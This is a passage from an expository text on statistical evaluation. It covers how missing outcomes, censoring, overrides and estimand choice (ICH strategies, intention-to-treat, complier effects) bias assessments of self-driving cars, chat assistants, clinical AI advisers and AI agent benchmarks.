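When recording depends only on task size, the analyst can correct the error by weighting small and large tasks equally, as they were at the start. This requires some recorded outcomes for tasks of each size, which is the positivity condition again. The same adjustment removes hardly any of the error when recording depends on success. The class of missingness also depends on what the analyst has measured. If nobody had noted task size, the data in the middle row would be missing not at random, because large tasks fail more often and leave fewer records.

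Gaps in real data often have several causes. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, treat them as a mixture of two kinds, where the analyst can't tell which missing case belongs to which. Applied to a single arm of an experiment, their formula for the error becomes

true rate = recorded rate + π × (rate among informative losses − recorded rate),

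where π is the share of all cases lost for a reason connected with the outcome. Say that server outages wipe out 20% of a coding tool's sessions at random, crashes of the tool itself wipe out another 10%, and the remaining sessions have a 90% success rate. If only 20% of the crashed sessions achieved what the user wanted, the true rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.9) = 83%. The outages lost twice as many sessions as the crashes but contributed nothing to the error, so the percentage of missing data is a poor guide to how wrong a result is.

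The same formula explains why a comparison between two arms can be correct even when neither arm's rate is. If both arms have the same error, it cancels out. If one AI crashes more often than the other, or hands over more cases, the arms have different errors, which don't fully cancel.

### Why the recorded data can't settle the matter

An analyst can find evidence against "completely at random" in the data. If 40% of the small tasks have a recorded outcome and only 10% of the large ones do, size clearly matters. Nothing similar can distinguish "at random, given X" from "not at random". For any group of cases with the same X,

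P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0).

The data provide everything on the right except P(Y = 1 | R = 0), the success rate among the unrecorded cases. In the last row of the table, 125 of the 500 large tasks have a recorded outcome, and the tool solved 100 of them (80%). Suppose one analyst assumes that it also solved 80% of the other 375, while another assumes 40%, which is the true rate. Both assumptions are consistent with the 125 records, and a larger sample with outcomes missing in the same way would not show which is correct.

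Molenberghs and colleagues proved this in general. For any model fitted to a data set on the assumption that outcomes are missing not at random, there is another that fits the recorded data exactly as well and in which they are missing at random. The second model keeps everything the first implies about the recorded values and replaces only its predictions for the missing ones. A good fit is therefore no evidence that a model is right about why data are missing. Some statistical tests are meant to detect data missing not at random, but their results are valid only if the particular form of model they assume is correct.

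The paper's example is a survey that could later be checked against the actual vote. A month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, the government asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Staying at home would count as a no. A quarter of them answered "don't know" to at least one of these questions. Leaving those people out gives an estimate of 92.9% for the yes vote. Earlier researchers estimated 89.2% by assuming that the answers were missing at random, 88.3% when they also used a third question about secession, and 78.2% from a model in which the answers were missing not at random. Molenberghs and colleagues compared nine models with different assumptions about the "don't know" answers and got estimates ranging from 74.1% to 89.2%.

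The actual figure was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using "missing at random" as the main analysis, and for opinion surveys it is some support. But the estimates could be judged only against the plebiscite result, because nothing in the survey could show which one was good. There is also less reason to expect "missing at random" to give a good estimate when somebody stops the recording because things are going wrong.

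### Informative censoring

Some outcomes are measured as the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a car's first crash. Let T be the time until the event and C the time at which observation stops. The analyst sees only the earlier of the two, and the case is "censored" if that is C. Censoring is non-informative if T and C are independent among cases with the same X in the same arm, and informative otherwise.

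Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis*, give the example of patients with severe disease who leave a trial for palliative care and tend to die soon after. The usual survival methods, including the Kaplan–Meier curve, in effect assume that patients who leave go on to face the same risk as comparable patients who stay. If they face a higher risk, the curve overestimates survival. Wang and colleagues show that with this kind of dropout, called informative censoring, even data from infinitely many patients wouldn't be enough to determine the average survival time, because nobody observes how long the departed patients lived.

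Users also leave AI products. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google, and had a language model classify the tone of their prompts from extremely negative to extremely positive. Developers whose prompts were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant at all in the next. The correlation was weak (0.15) and doesn't prove that bad answers drove them away. Still, if a company measures satisfaction only among current users, the average will rise when the most frustrated ones leave, even if the product hasn't improved.

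### The safety driver

The automated car with a safety driver is a more extreme case, because the driver ends the recording by taking over and tries to do so just before the bad outcome. In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 automated trips, of which 50 would end in a crash if nobody intervened. The driver takes over in 45 of these, avoiding the crash each time, and in 55 others that would have ended without a crash anyway.

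| | Would crash without a driver | Would not crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| No takeover | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| All trips | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 uninterrupted trips, 5 ended in a crash, or 0.6%. If nobody intervened, the system would crash on 50 of 1,000 trips, or 5%, about nine times as often. Y = 1 means that a trip would end in a crash if nobody intervened, and R = 1 means that nobody did. P(R = 1 | Y = 1) is 5/50, or 10%, while P(R = 1 | Y = 0) is 895/950, or 94%, so the outcomes are missing not at random. Data on weather and traffic would help only to the extent that they captured what alarmed the driver.

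A better driver makes the same car look safer. If the driver had caught 49 of the 50 dangerous trips instead of 45, the rate on uninterrupted trips would have been 1 in 896, about a fifth of what it was.

The company could also divide the five crashes by all 1,000 trips, which gives 0.5%. This is the correct crash rate for the system and driver together, and it is the figure a company needs if it plans to keep its drivers. Using it to justify removing the drivers would be an error, because the relevant figure is then 5%.

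Five Waymo employees faced this problem in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with trained operators at the wheel and 65,000 miles without them. Whenever an operator had taken over, the researchers used the recorded sensor data to simulate what the car's own software would have done from that moment. If the car's simulated path overlapped another road user's recorded path, they replaced the recorded path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.

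Schwall and colleagues reported 18 actual contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and 29 simulated ones. Counting only the actual contacts would have left out 29 of the 47, including five of the eight serious enough to set off an airbag, even though more than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact, compared with 55% in the invented example. Waymo counted every time the automated mode ended, and only a tiny fraction of those takeovers had to do with safety. The 29 simulated contacts are predictions that depend on Waymo's model of human reactions, which allowed only one reaction to each situation. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive.

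### Who rates a chat assistant

Few users rate the answers they get. Nam and colleagues found a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of the turns in Google's coding assistant. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) found ratings on 5.55% of 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform. When so few users leave ratings, one group can easily be several times as likely to leave them as another.

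The ratings can be mostly high or mixed. On the fundraising platform, 2,755 of the 3,911 ratings were fives and only 355 were below four. For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put online in 2022, slightly under half of the ratings were thumbs-up. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) paid independent judges to assess a sample of the chatbot's messages, and the judges rated 83.1% of them good.

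Roughly 20 of the 35 points in the gap come from users and judges disagreeing about the same messages, and only about 15 from which messages got a rating. The judges also assessed messages that users had rated. They approved of 90% of the messages with a thumbs up and between 38% and 71% of those with a thumbs down, depending on the user's complaint. Weighted by the number of messages of each kind, that comes to about 68% of all rated messages, compared with 82.5% of unrated ones.

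Potteiger, who works for a company that analyses customer conversations, tried to make up for missing ratings by having GPT-5.4 estimate each customer's satisfaction from the text. Among rated conversations, the estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the customers' own ratings and identified 31% of the low ones. Potteiger proposes using the estimates for unrated conversations. This assumes that the same words indicate the same level of satisfaction whether or not the customer leaves a rating, so that ratings are "missing at random, given the text". A customer who politely gives up and leaves without rating would violate this assumption, and there is no way to tell from the rated conversations how many such customers there are.

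### Correcting the ratings with outside knowledge

Two Cisco engineers have modelled the rating process directly. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, sort conversations into topics and give each topic three unknown numbers: the share q of satisfactory conversations, the chance a that a user rates a satisfactory one, and the chance b that a user rates an unsatisfactory one. They assume that users who rate do so honestly. Then, per conversation,

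thumbs up = q × a, and thumbs down = (1 − q) × b.

The naive estimate of quality is the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, which equals q / (q + (1 − q) × b/a). This estimate is correct only if a = b.

There are two equations here and three unknowns. Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations on one topic, with 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down. The naive estimate is 44%, but all three rows below produce exactly these counts, give or take rounding:

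| Satisfactory conversations (q) | Satisfied users who rate (a) | Dissatisfied users who rate (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 44% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

Statisticians call q "non-identifiable" here. Ten times as many conversations would multiply both counts by ten and leave all three rows possible. To choose among them, the company needs information about a and b that the thumbs don't provide.

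Morandi and Viswanathan tested how much such knowledge helps on UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 has scored from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 answers to 5,000 prompts and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. They grouped the prompts into 18 topics and dropped about half of the answers because their prompts fitted no topic. Of the remaining 10,232 answers, 62.5% were satisfactory. They then hid these labels and simulated which users would leave a rating. In each topic, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users left one, and dissatisfied users were more likely to do so, by a factor drawn at random between 1 and some maximum.

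With a maximum of 10, the estimate from the thumbs was that 26% of the answers were satisfactory, which was 36 points too low. The researchers also fitted four Bayesian models without specific knowledge of the response rates. Their estimates were off by 22 to 33 points, some too high and others too low. A model that assumed a = b within each topic estimated quality at 36%, while one that let a and b differ but used the same pair for every topic estimated it at 85%.

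The fifth, "informed" model included outside knowledge as prior distributions (ranges of plausible values that a Bayesian analysis starts from), centred on 7% for a and 2.5 for the ratio b/a. Its estimate was 55%, 8 points too low.

| Largest possible ratio b/a | Error of naive estimate | Errors of the four models without outside knowledge | Error of informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 1 to 11 points | 12.5 points |
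| 3 | 18 points | 13 to 27 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 36 points | 22 to 33 points | 8 points |
| 30 | 43 points | 16 to 36 points | 13 points |

The paper's abstract gives the naive error across these settings as 25 to 43 points, but in the detailed results the lowest naive error is 2.5 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the informed model's error was five times that of counting thumbs, because the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there. In the other settings it did much better than counting thumbs, and its error was between 4 and 13 points across all settings.

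How far this applies to a real product depends on where the outside knowledge comes from. The simulation was built so that this knowledge was close to the truth. The average response rate of satisfied users was 7%, where the prior was centred, and with a maximum of 10 the typical ratio was about 3. For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating a and b/a from the company's dashboard by provisionally assuming that q is 50%. For the 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, this gives a = 3.2% and b/a = 1.25. But putting those values back into the equations returns q = 50%, as it would for any counts.

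They argue that this isn't circular, because the priors are wide and the assumed q makes little difference as long as the true q is between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than reasonable for any commercial product. But their introduction cites a production system where the ratings indicated 34% quality and the true figure was supposedly 83%. If topics played no part in that gap, dissatisfied users must have been about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, whereas the paper gives 1.5 to 6 as the usual range. The two figures also aren't independent evidence. They come from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-corrected multi-agent user feedback analysis system for LLM performance optimization*, a defensive publication (a public record of an invention, meant to stop others from patenting it) by one of the same authors.

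Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend comparing the estimate with a small set of conversations that people have judged. If the company picks those conversations at random, they may be more useful than the model. Judging 200 would measure a quality of 80% to within about 6 points. The informed model's 95% intervals contained the truth in all 50 repetitions of the simulation, but they were typically 40 points wide, even with about 1,700 ratings. The company would still have to decide whose opinion counts, since BlenderBot's judges liked many messages that its users had marked as bad.

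## Deciding which effect to estimate

Even with a record of every outcome, an evaluator must choose what to calculate from them. Suppose an AI adviser recommends, for each patient who comes to hospital with pneumonia, whether to admit them or treat them at home. Doctors sometimes override the adviser, and sometimes they switch it off. Somebody who asks whether it works could mean any of three things:

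- Do patients do better when the hospital installs it?
- How often is its advice right?
- Would patients do better if doctors always followed it?

Accurate advice doesn't help if doctors ignore it or would have done the same thing without it. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed ten studies of AI advice for family doctors and other primary care staff. One program detected melanomas with an AUC of 0.960, but every suspicious mark in that study went through the usual work-up regardless, so the result doesn't show whether the program changed anyone's treatment. Only two of the ten were trials that measured outcomes such as symptoms or daily functioning, and neither showed a benefit.

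An experiment on bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closer to answering all three questions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 hearings. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw whether a risk assessment tool recommended cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of the hearings where the judge couldn't see it and 25% where the judge could. Seeing the recommendation did not reduce the judge's error rate.

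A decision counted as an error if the judge demanded bail from somebody who would have behaved well without it, or released somebody without bail who then misbehaved. This is a selective labels problem, because nobody knows how the defendants who were given bail would have behaved without it. The error rate in each arm is therefore unknown, but the difference between the arms can be estimated. The number of unnecessary bail decisions equals the number of defendants who would behave well if released without bail, minus the number who were released that way and did behave well. The first number is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance, so it cancels when one arm's errors are subtracted from the other's.

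It doesn't cancel when the comparison is with a judge who always follows the tool. No arm of the trial required this, so when the tool recommended release but the judge demanded bail, we don't know what would have happened if the judge had followed the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues could give only a range for that comparison, but it was narrow enough to show that always following the tool would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting both missed court dates and new violent crime.

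### Five ways to treat an override

ICH, the international council that harmonises drug-trial rules, gives drug companies and regulators a vocabulary for such choices in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), the original of the FDA guideline. An estimand is the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. Its definition covers the patients, treatments, outcome and summary figure, such as a difference in recovery rates. It must also cover intercurrent events, which occur after treatment starts and either change what the outcome means or prevent it from existing. ICH doesn't regard these events as flaws in a trial, since they happen in ordinary care too. For the pneumonia adviser, overrides and switch-offs are intercurrent events.

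A hypothetical trial randomly assigns 20,000 patients to two equal arms. The software stores the adviser's recommendation for every patient, but doctors can see it in only one arm. The outcome is recovery within 30 days, which the hospital checks for every patient. The example assumes that advice about one patient does not affect how doctors treat others.

| | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
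| Adviser's arm: doctor followed the advice | 7,300 | 6,060 (83%) |
| Adviser's arm: doctor overrode it | 1,700 | 860 (51%) |
| Adviser's arm: adviser switched off | 1,000 | 680 (68%) |
| Adviser's arm, everyone | 10,000 | 7,600 (76%) |
| Other arm, everyone | 10,000 | 7,400 (74%) |

ICH lists five strategies for dealing with an intercurrent event, and each defines a different effect.

The *treatment policy* strategy uses every patient's outcome, whether or not the event happened. It estimates the adviser's lead at 2 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.2). This is the intention-to-treat comparison, because overrides and switch-offs are part of what the hospital gets when it installs the adviser. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues, 2025) points out that many analyses labelled "intention-to-treat" left out what happened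 to patients after the event, and so may have estimated a hypothetical effect by accident.

A *hypothetical* strategy estimates the result the trial would have had without the event. This could be useful if, for example, the switch-offs came from a faulty server that the hospital is about to replace. The adviser's arm had 200 extra recoveries, presumably all among the 9,000 patients for whom it was on. If the other 1,000 would have benefited equally, the effect without switch-offs is 200/9,000, or 2.2 percentage points. But those patients might not have benefited equally if the server failed mostly on busy nights.

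Estimating the adviser's effect if doctors never overrode it is much harder. Doctors overrode it for 1,700 patients, and another 300, treated while it was off, got the opposite of its stored recommendation. Nobody knows how these 2,000 patients would have done with the recommended treatment. The recovery rate if doctors always followed the adviser could therefore be anywhere from 65.6% to 85.6%, compared with 74% without it. So although the trial is large and has no missing outcomes, it can't establish whether always following the adviser would help or harm patients.

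Under a *composite* strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome. If overrides and switch-offs count as failures, the success rate in the adviser's arm is 61%, and the adviser seems to lower the rate by 13 percentage points. But 1,540 of the patients counted as failures recovered, some perhaps because a doctor overrode bad advice. ICH's examples of suitable events are bad in themselves, such as death or having to stop a drug because it is toxic. A crash of the adviser that delays treatment would be closer to these examples, as would an AI agent abandoning its task.

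The *while on treatment* strategy uses only what happened before the event, so it can't be used when the only outcome is measured after 30 days. It could be applied to an adviser that sets a drug dose every day, by counting dosing errors until somebody switches the adviser off. But if doctors switch it off at its first serious error, the count will include at most one serious error per patient, however many the adviser would have gone on to make.

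A *principal stratum* strategy restricts the comparison to one kind of patient, defined by what would happen in either arm, such as patients whose doctors would follow the adviser if they saw it. In one arm, these are the 7,300 patients whose doctors did follow it, but their counterparts in the other arm cannot be told apart from the other patients. ICH warns that comparing patients who had no event in one arm with patients who had none in the other is very difficult to justify.

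An evaluator can combine strategies, such as treatment policy for overrides and a hypothetical strategy for server failures, as long as the trial records why the adviser was off. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Fang and Jin, 2025) adds a sixth strategy, competing risk, for outcomes that another event can make impossible, as when death from a heart attack rules out death from cancer.

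### Why missing data is a separate matter

The hospital can still record a patient's outcome after an override, just as a trial can after a patient stops taking a drug. ICH doesn't count leaving the study as an intercurrent event; it may instead leave the patient's outcome missing. How to treat overrides is part of defining the effect to estimate, so it should be decided before the trial. Missing outcomes make that effect harder to estimate.

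The same missing data can matter for one estimand and not for another. Suppose the hospital had stopped collecting outcomes whenever the adviser was off. The treatment policy comparison would lack 1,000 outcomes it needs, but the data for an analysis of the adviser's performance up to the switch-off would be complete. Filling in the missing outcomes by assuming that these patients did as well as the rest of their arm would raise the adviser's lead from 2 points to 2.9. ICH says this kind of assumption is often implausible and recommends recording why each outcome is missing, because "loss to follow-up" may mean that a patient stopped a treatment that wasn't working.

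Statisticians don't always distinguish choosing which effect to estimate from making assumptions about lost data. Fang and Jin handle censoring with the hypothetical strategy, by imagining a trial in which nobody was censored. That reasonably describes what most survival analyses do, but it can make an assumption about lost data look like a choice of which effect to estimate.

### The October 2026 critique

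*Estimand frameworks for causal inference* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) objects that investigators who use the ICH framework list the intercurrent events before fully describing the treatments. Whether an event is a deviation depends on that description. If the hospital's protocol requires doctors to follow the adviser unless they can write down a medical reason not to, a doctor who overrides it and writes down such a reason has followed the protocol, and only an override without one needs special handling.

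Of the five strategies, they accept treatment policy, which corresponds to the effect of assignment, and composite, which is a different choice of outcome. They object to "while on treatment" because it describes what an analyst does with the data and leaves the effect undefined. An effect in a principal stratum is of little direct use to somebody deciding whom to treat, because nobody can identify the stratum's members in practice. They think hypothetical strategies lump together scenarios that could happen, such as everyone following a sensible protocol, with ones that couldn't, such as patients taking a drug regardless of serious side effects.

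Hernán and colleagues prefer to specify a "target trial", the randomised trial that would answer the question, even if the data come from somewhere else. Investigators write down who is eligible, which strategies they are comparing, how people are assigned to them, what the outcome is, when follow-up starts and ends, and which contrast they want. The contrast is usually either the effect of assignment or the per-protocol effect, which is the effect if everybody had followed the protocol. People often confuse the per-protocol effect with the effect among those who did follow the protocol.

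Hernán helped originate the target trial framework and co-wrote Murray's guidelines, so this comparison isn't neutral. Parts of it also seem too harsh. Hernán and colleagues write that the ICH addendum says little about the assumptions behind an estimate, but it discusses them for each strategy and warns that several strategies need strong assumptions. It also lets investigators include expected changes of treatment in the definition of the treatment. Hernán and colleagues accept that the two frameworks sometimes define the same estimand.

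Their advice to describe the strategy first is still valuable for AI, because "using the adviser" can mean many different things. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, likewise recommends that a target trial of an AI define both the model and the clinical action its output triggers. Two hospitals with the same pneumonia adviser are testing different strategies if one lets a junior doctor dismiss the advice and the other requires a call to a consultant.

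### The effect on decisions that the adviser changes

Researchers can study one principal stratum with surprisingly few assumptions. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, classify decisions by what the doctor would do with and without the advice. In some decisions, the doctor would agree with the adviser either way, and in others the doctor would disagree either way. In "yielding" decisions, the doctor would disagree without seeing the advice but agrees after seeing it. In "contrarian" decisions, the doctor would agree without seeing the advice, but seeing it leads the doctor to disagree.

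Let Q = 1 if the doctor's decision matches the stored recommendation. In the invented trial, decisions matched for 7,000 of the 10,000 patients whose doctors couldn't see the advice, and 5,880 of those 7,000 recovered. In the adviser's arm they matched for 8,000, including 700 patients treated while it was off. If there are no contrarian decisions, the advice changed 1,000 decisions. The effect among them is

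(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[Q | Z = 1] − E[Q | Z = 0]) = (0.76 − 0.74) / (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.20.

Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. The reasoning behind it is that the advice can only have helped or harmed patients whose treatment it changed, so the whole difference of 200 recoveries belongs to those 1,000 patients. Subtraction also fills in the rest of the picture:

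| Doctor's decision | Patients in each arm | Recovered without advice | Recovered with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the adviser either way | 7,000 | 84% | 84% |
| Disagrees either way | 2,000 | 52% | 52% |
| Changes to agree | 1,000 | 48% | 68% |
| All | 10,000 | 74% | 76% |

The confidence interval is wide, from about 9 to 31 points. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with patients whose doctors overrode it would give 83% − 51% = 32 points, but much of that difference is because the second group was harder to treat.

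The formula needs four assumptions. Assignment must be random, and the advice must change at least some decisions, or the formula divides by zero. There must be no contrarian decisions. Assignment must not affect recovery except through the decision to admit or send home. This last assumption would fail if reading the advice delayed treatment, or if a warning made doctors check on a patient more often after admission. The data can confirm that the advice changed decisions, but no test can prove the last two assumptions.

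Some trial designs guarantee part of this. Murray and colleagues discuss a Norwegian trial that invited people to a single bowel cancer screening. About 65% of those invited came, and people who weren't invited could not get the test, so there were no contrarians. Among women, an invitation lowered the 15-year risk of colorectal cancer by an estimated 0.19 percentage points (confidence interval from a reduction of 0.49 to an increase of 0.11). Among women who would accept an invitation, the estimated reduction was 0.27 points (from a reduction of 0.72 to an increase of 0.18). The division enlarged both the estimated effect and its uncertainty, so it added no evidence that screening works.

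We also can't infer from it what would happen if everyone complied. Without further assumptions, the Norwegian data were consistent with the 10-year risk of death from any cause falling by as much as 5.9 points or rising by as much as 29.3 if everyone had attended, although an invitation lowered it by only 0.2. Likewise, the pneumonia adviser's 20-point effect applies to the decisions it changed, and doctors may have had good reasons for the 1,700 overrides.

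The critics' objection to principal strata applies here too, because no hospital can pick out the 1,000 patients. But an engineer might not need to. Wang and Baiocchi show that we can learn the average characteristics of yielding decisions from the data, and the effect is a useful check on how doctors use the advice. Suppose the outcome is whether a two-way decision was correct. An adviser that is right in 80% of the decisions it changes corrects a mistake in 80% of them and introduces one in 20%, a net gain of 60 points. If its overall accuracy is 80% but the gain is only 20 points, it was right in only 60% of the decisions it changed, so doctors may be giving way to it in the wrong cases.

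### The case for intention-to-treat as the main analysis

The argument for the pneumonia trial has five premises:

1. A coin toss decides each patient's arm, so the arms are alike at the start, apart from luck.
2. Overrides and switch-offs happen later and may depend on how ill the patient is, so excluding or regrouping patients because of them can make the arms unlike.
3. If every outcome is known and patients don't affect one another, comparing the full arms therefore gives a fair estimate of the effect of installing the adviser.
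4. The hospital's choice is whether to install it. It can't choose for each patient whether the doctor will agree.
5. Doctors will use the adviser after the trial much as they did during it.

It follows that the hospital should base its decision mainly on the intention-to-treat comparison.

The first three premises are hard to dispute in a well-run trial. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of doctors making diagnoses with a language model, shows why excluding participants is risky. Six of its 70 doctors didn't follow the instructions for every case, and all six were in the arm that consulted the AI for a second opinion. The investigators kept them in the analysis. Dropping them would have removed the least compliant doctors from only one arm.

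Another attraction is that if the advice affects nobody, the expected difference is zero however many doctors follow it. Murray and colleagues caution that this holds in blinded trials but can fail when people know their assignment. Doctors know whether they can see an adviser, and might take more care just because they are trying something new.

The fourth premise is true of a hospital manager but less true of an engineer, who can change how the advice looks, or of a doctor deciding whether to follow a recommendation on the screen. The fifth premise is an assumption about the future. Most objections to intention-to-treat are objections to one of these two premises.

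### Quality and uptake

An intention-to-treat estimate reflects both the quality of the advice and how much doctors use it. An adviser that changes 10% of decisions can't raise the recovery rate by more than 10 percentage points, even if its advice is perfect. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, describes an AI that found many more potentially missing diagnoses than standard practice. Doctors accepted few of its alerts, and measures of the quality of care did not improve significantly.

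Hernán and colleagues reply to a common version of this complaint, that the result is "biased towards the null", by saying that it is an unbiased estimate of the effect of assignment and looks biased only to someone who wanted a different effect. Poor uptake is a real defect of the product for the manager, but the engineer can't tell from a null result whether to improve the advice or its delivery. ICH recommends supplementing a treatment policy result with an analysis of the intercurrent events, which here would mean publishing how often doctors in each arm agreed with the recommendation.

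How an AI tool is delivered can matter a great deal. In one trial in Jain and colleagues' review, clinics that had an AI marker for dementia diagnosed the condition in 10.3% of patients, compared with 12.4% under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. Where clinics combined the marker with a patient questionnaire, the figure was 15.4%. The questionnaire may account for the entire increase, since none of the trial's three arms used the questionnaire alone.

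### Other places and later years

A result that depends on doctors' habits may not hold where the habits differ. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues describe cancer trials in which patients in the control arm may switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. The comparison is then of little use to a health system where nobody could switch because the drug isn't available yet. An AI trial would have the same problem if doctors without the adviser consulted a chatbot on their phones. Germany's institute for assessing treatments opposes moving away from treatment policy, except for events like death, because the alternatives rest on assumptions that nobody can verify, but NICE, its counterpart in England and Wales, accepts that other strategies might be useful.

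Publishing the uptake helps here too. If the pneumonia adviser changed 25% of decisions at another hospital, and each change brought the same 20-point gain, the effect of installing it there would be 5 points. But the gain per change would be smaller if the extra changes came from doctors who accept its advice too readily, as they might.

Doctors' habits also change within one hospital. Wang and Baiocchi define the effect of deploying an AI adviser everywhere as the difference between doctors who have always had it and doctors who never have. They divide this into an immediate effect, on a doctor seeing the advice for the first time, and a habituation effect from repeated use. If doctors learn to ignore the alerts, or to trust them blindly, an early benefit can shrink or turn into harm. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, only 51 examined how the effect changed with repeated use or whether it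 lasted after the AI was gone, although every trial included people who used the AI more than once.

Randomizing individual patients can hide these changes, because doctors who treat some patients without the adviser have already learned from using it on others. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing doctors instead, so that some always have the adviser, some never do, and others start or stop at random times. The doctors who stop help researchers estimate the effect of switching the adviser off. If they do worse than colleagues who never had it, the adviser has eroded their skills, and an outage next year will be more dangerous than one in the first week of use.

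### Harm that low use conceals

Low uptake shrinks harmful effects as much as helpful ones, as it did with the hormone pills in the Women's Health Initiative. This is most dangerous in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that something new is at most a set margin worse than the existing option. A hospital might run one because the adviser saves doctors' time.

Suppose a hospital will accept an AI adviser that lowers the recovery rate by up to 3 percentage points. Suppose also that the advice is bad, and every 100 decisions it changes lead to 20 fewer recoveries. If it changes 10% of decisions, the recovery rate falls by 2 points, and a big enough trial will find the adviser acceptable. Once doctors come to trust the adviser and it changes 40% of decisions, the rate falls by 8 points. When only 10% of decisions change, a 3-point margin allows a loss of up to 30 recoveries per 100 changed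 decisions.

*Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* describes intention-to-treat as the recommended primary analysis for a trial meant to show that a treatment is better. In a trial meant to show that a treatment is no worse, the same analysis can make success easier. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, argued in comments on the draft addendum that the treatment policy strategy seemed inappropriate for such trials. The final addendum warns that patients' results can become more alike after they stop their assigned treatment, for reasons unrelated to how similar the treatments are, and suggests estimands that account for those events directly.

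Excluding the overrides would reintroduce the selection that random assignment removed. But including them with no other conditions would make an adviser that nobody looked at the easiest to prove no worse than having none. A hospital would do better to decide in advance how much the adviser must be used for the trial to count as a test, and to require an acceptable result for the changed decisions as well as for the arms as a whole.

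## Which runs and events count against the system

Two hypothetical AI agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A finishes 60 and gets 48 right. Agent B finishes 95 and gets 57 right.

| | Finished | Right | Right, as a share of finished tasks | Right, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 48 | 80% | 48% |
| Agent B | 95 | 57 | 60% | 57% |

Agent A leads the other agent by 20 points if the evaluator leaves out unfinished tasks, but trails by 9 if they count as failures. Both agents got the same 100 tasks, so comparing them on all 100 is fair in the same way as comparing patients by assigned arm in a trial. Comparing them only on finished tasks is unfair because A may have given up on the hard ones.

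But 48% could also be unfair to A. Suppose a power cut at the testing company, unrelated to A or the difficulty of the tasks, stopped k of the 40 unfinished tasks. If the evaluator leaves out only those, A's score is 48/(100 − k), which exceeds B's 57% once k reaches 16. The right ranking therefore depends on why A didn't finish, which neither percentage shows.

### Timeouts and other early stops

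A published ranking can be just as sensitive. Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialBench*, gave seven models 146 problems in analysing spatial biology data, which record where in a tissue different genes are active. Each model attempted each problem three times, making 438 attempts, or runs. The paper also breaks down the pass rates by how many steps a run took. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the breakdown covers only 311 runs, yet those 311 include all 88 of the passes behind its published accuracy of 20.1%. The published figure therefore counts the other 127 runs as failures. The arithmetic works out the same way for the other six models:

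| Model | Runs in the breakdown | Passes | Share of all 438 runs | Share of runs in the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 426 | 168 | 38.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 431 | 149 | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 421 | 124 | 28.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 425 | 120 | 27.4% | 28.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 336 | 108 | 24.7% | 32.1% |
| Grok-4 | 343 | 100 | 22.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 311 | 88 | 20.1% | 28.3% |

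Leaving out the missing runs would move Grok-4.1 from fifth place to third and bring Gemini level with GPT-5.1. Many of these places are uncertain anyway, because the confidence intervals extend 5 to 7 points either side of the published figures. Still, removing the missing runs from the denominator would raise three models' scores by 6 to 8 points and the others' by about one point.

The two Grok models caused at least some of their own failures. They reached the 100-step limit in 119 runs, all of which failed, and no other model ever reached it. They averaged more than seven formatting errors per run, and those errors used up steps. An analyst who excluded the 119 runs as incomplete would lose evidence of a defect.

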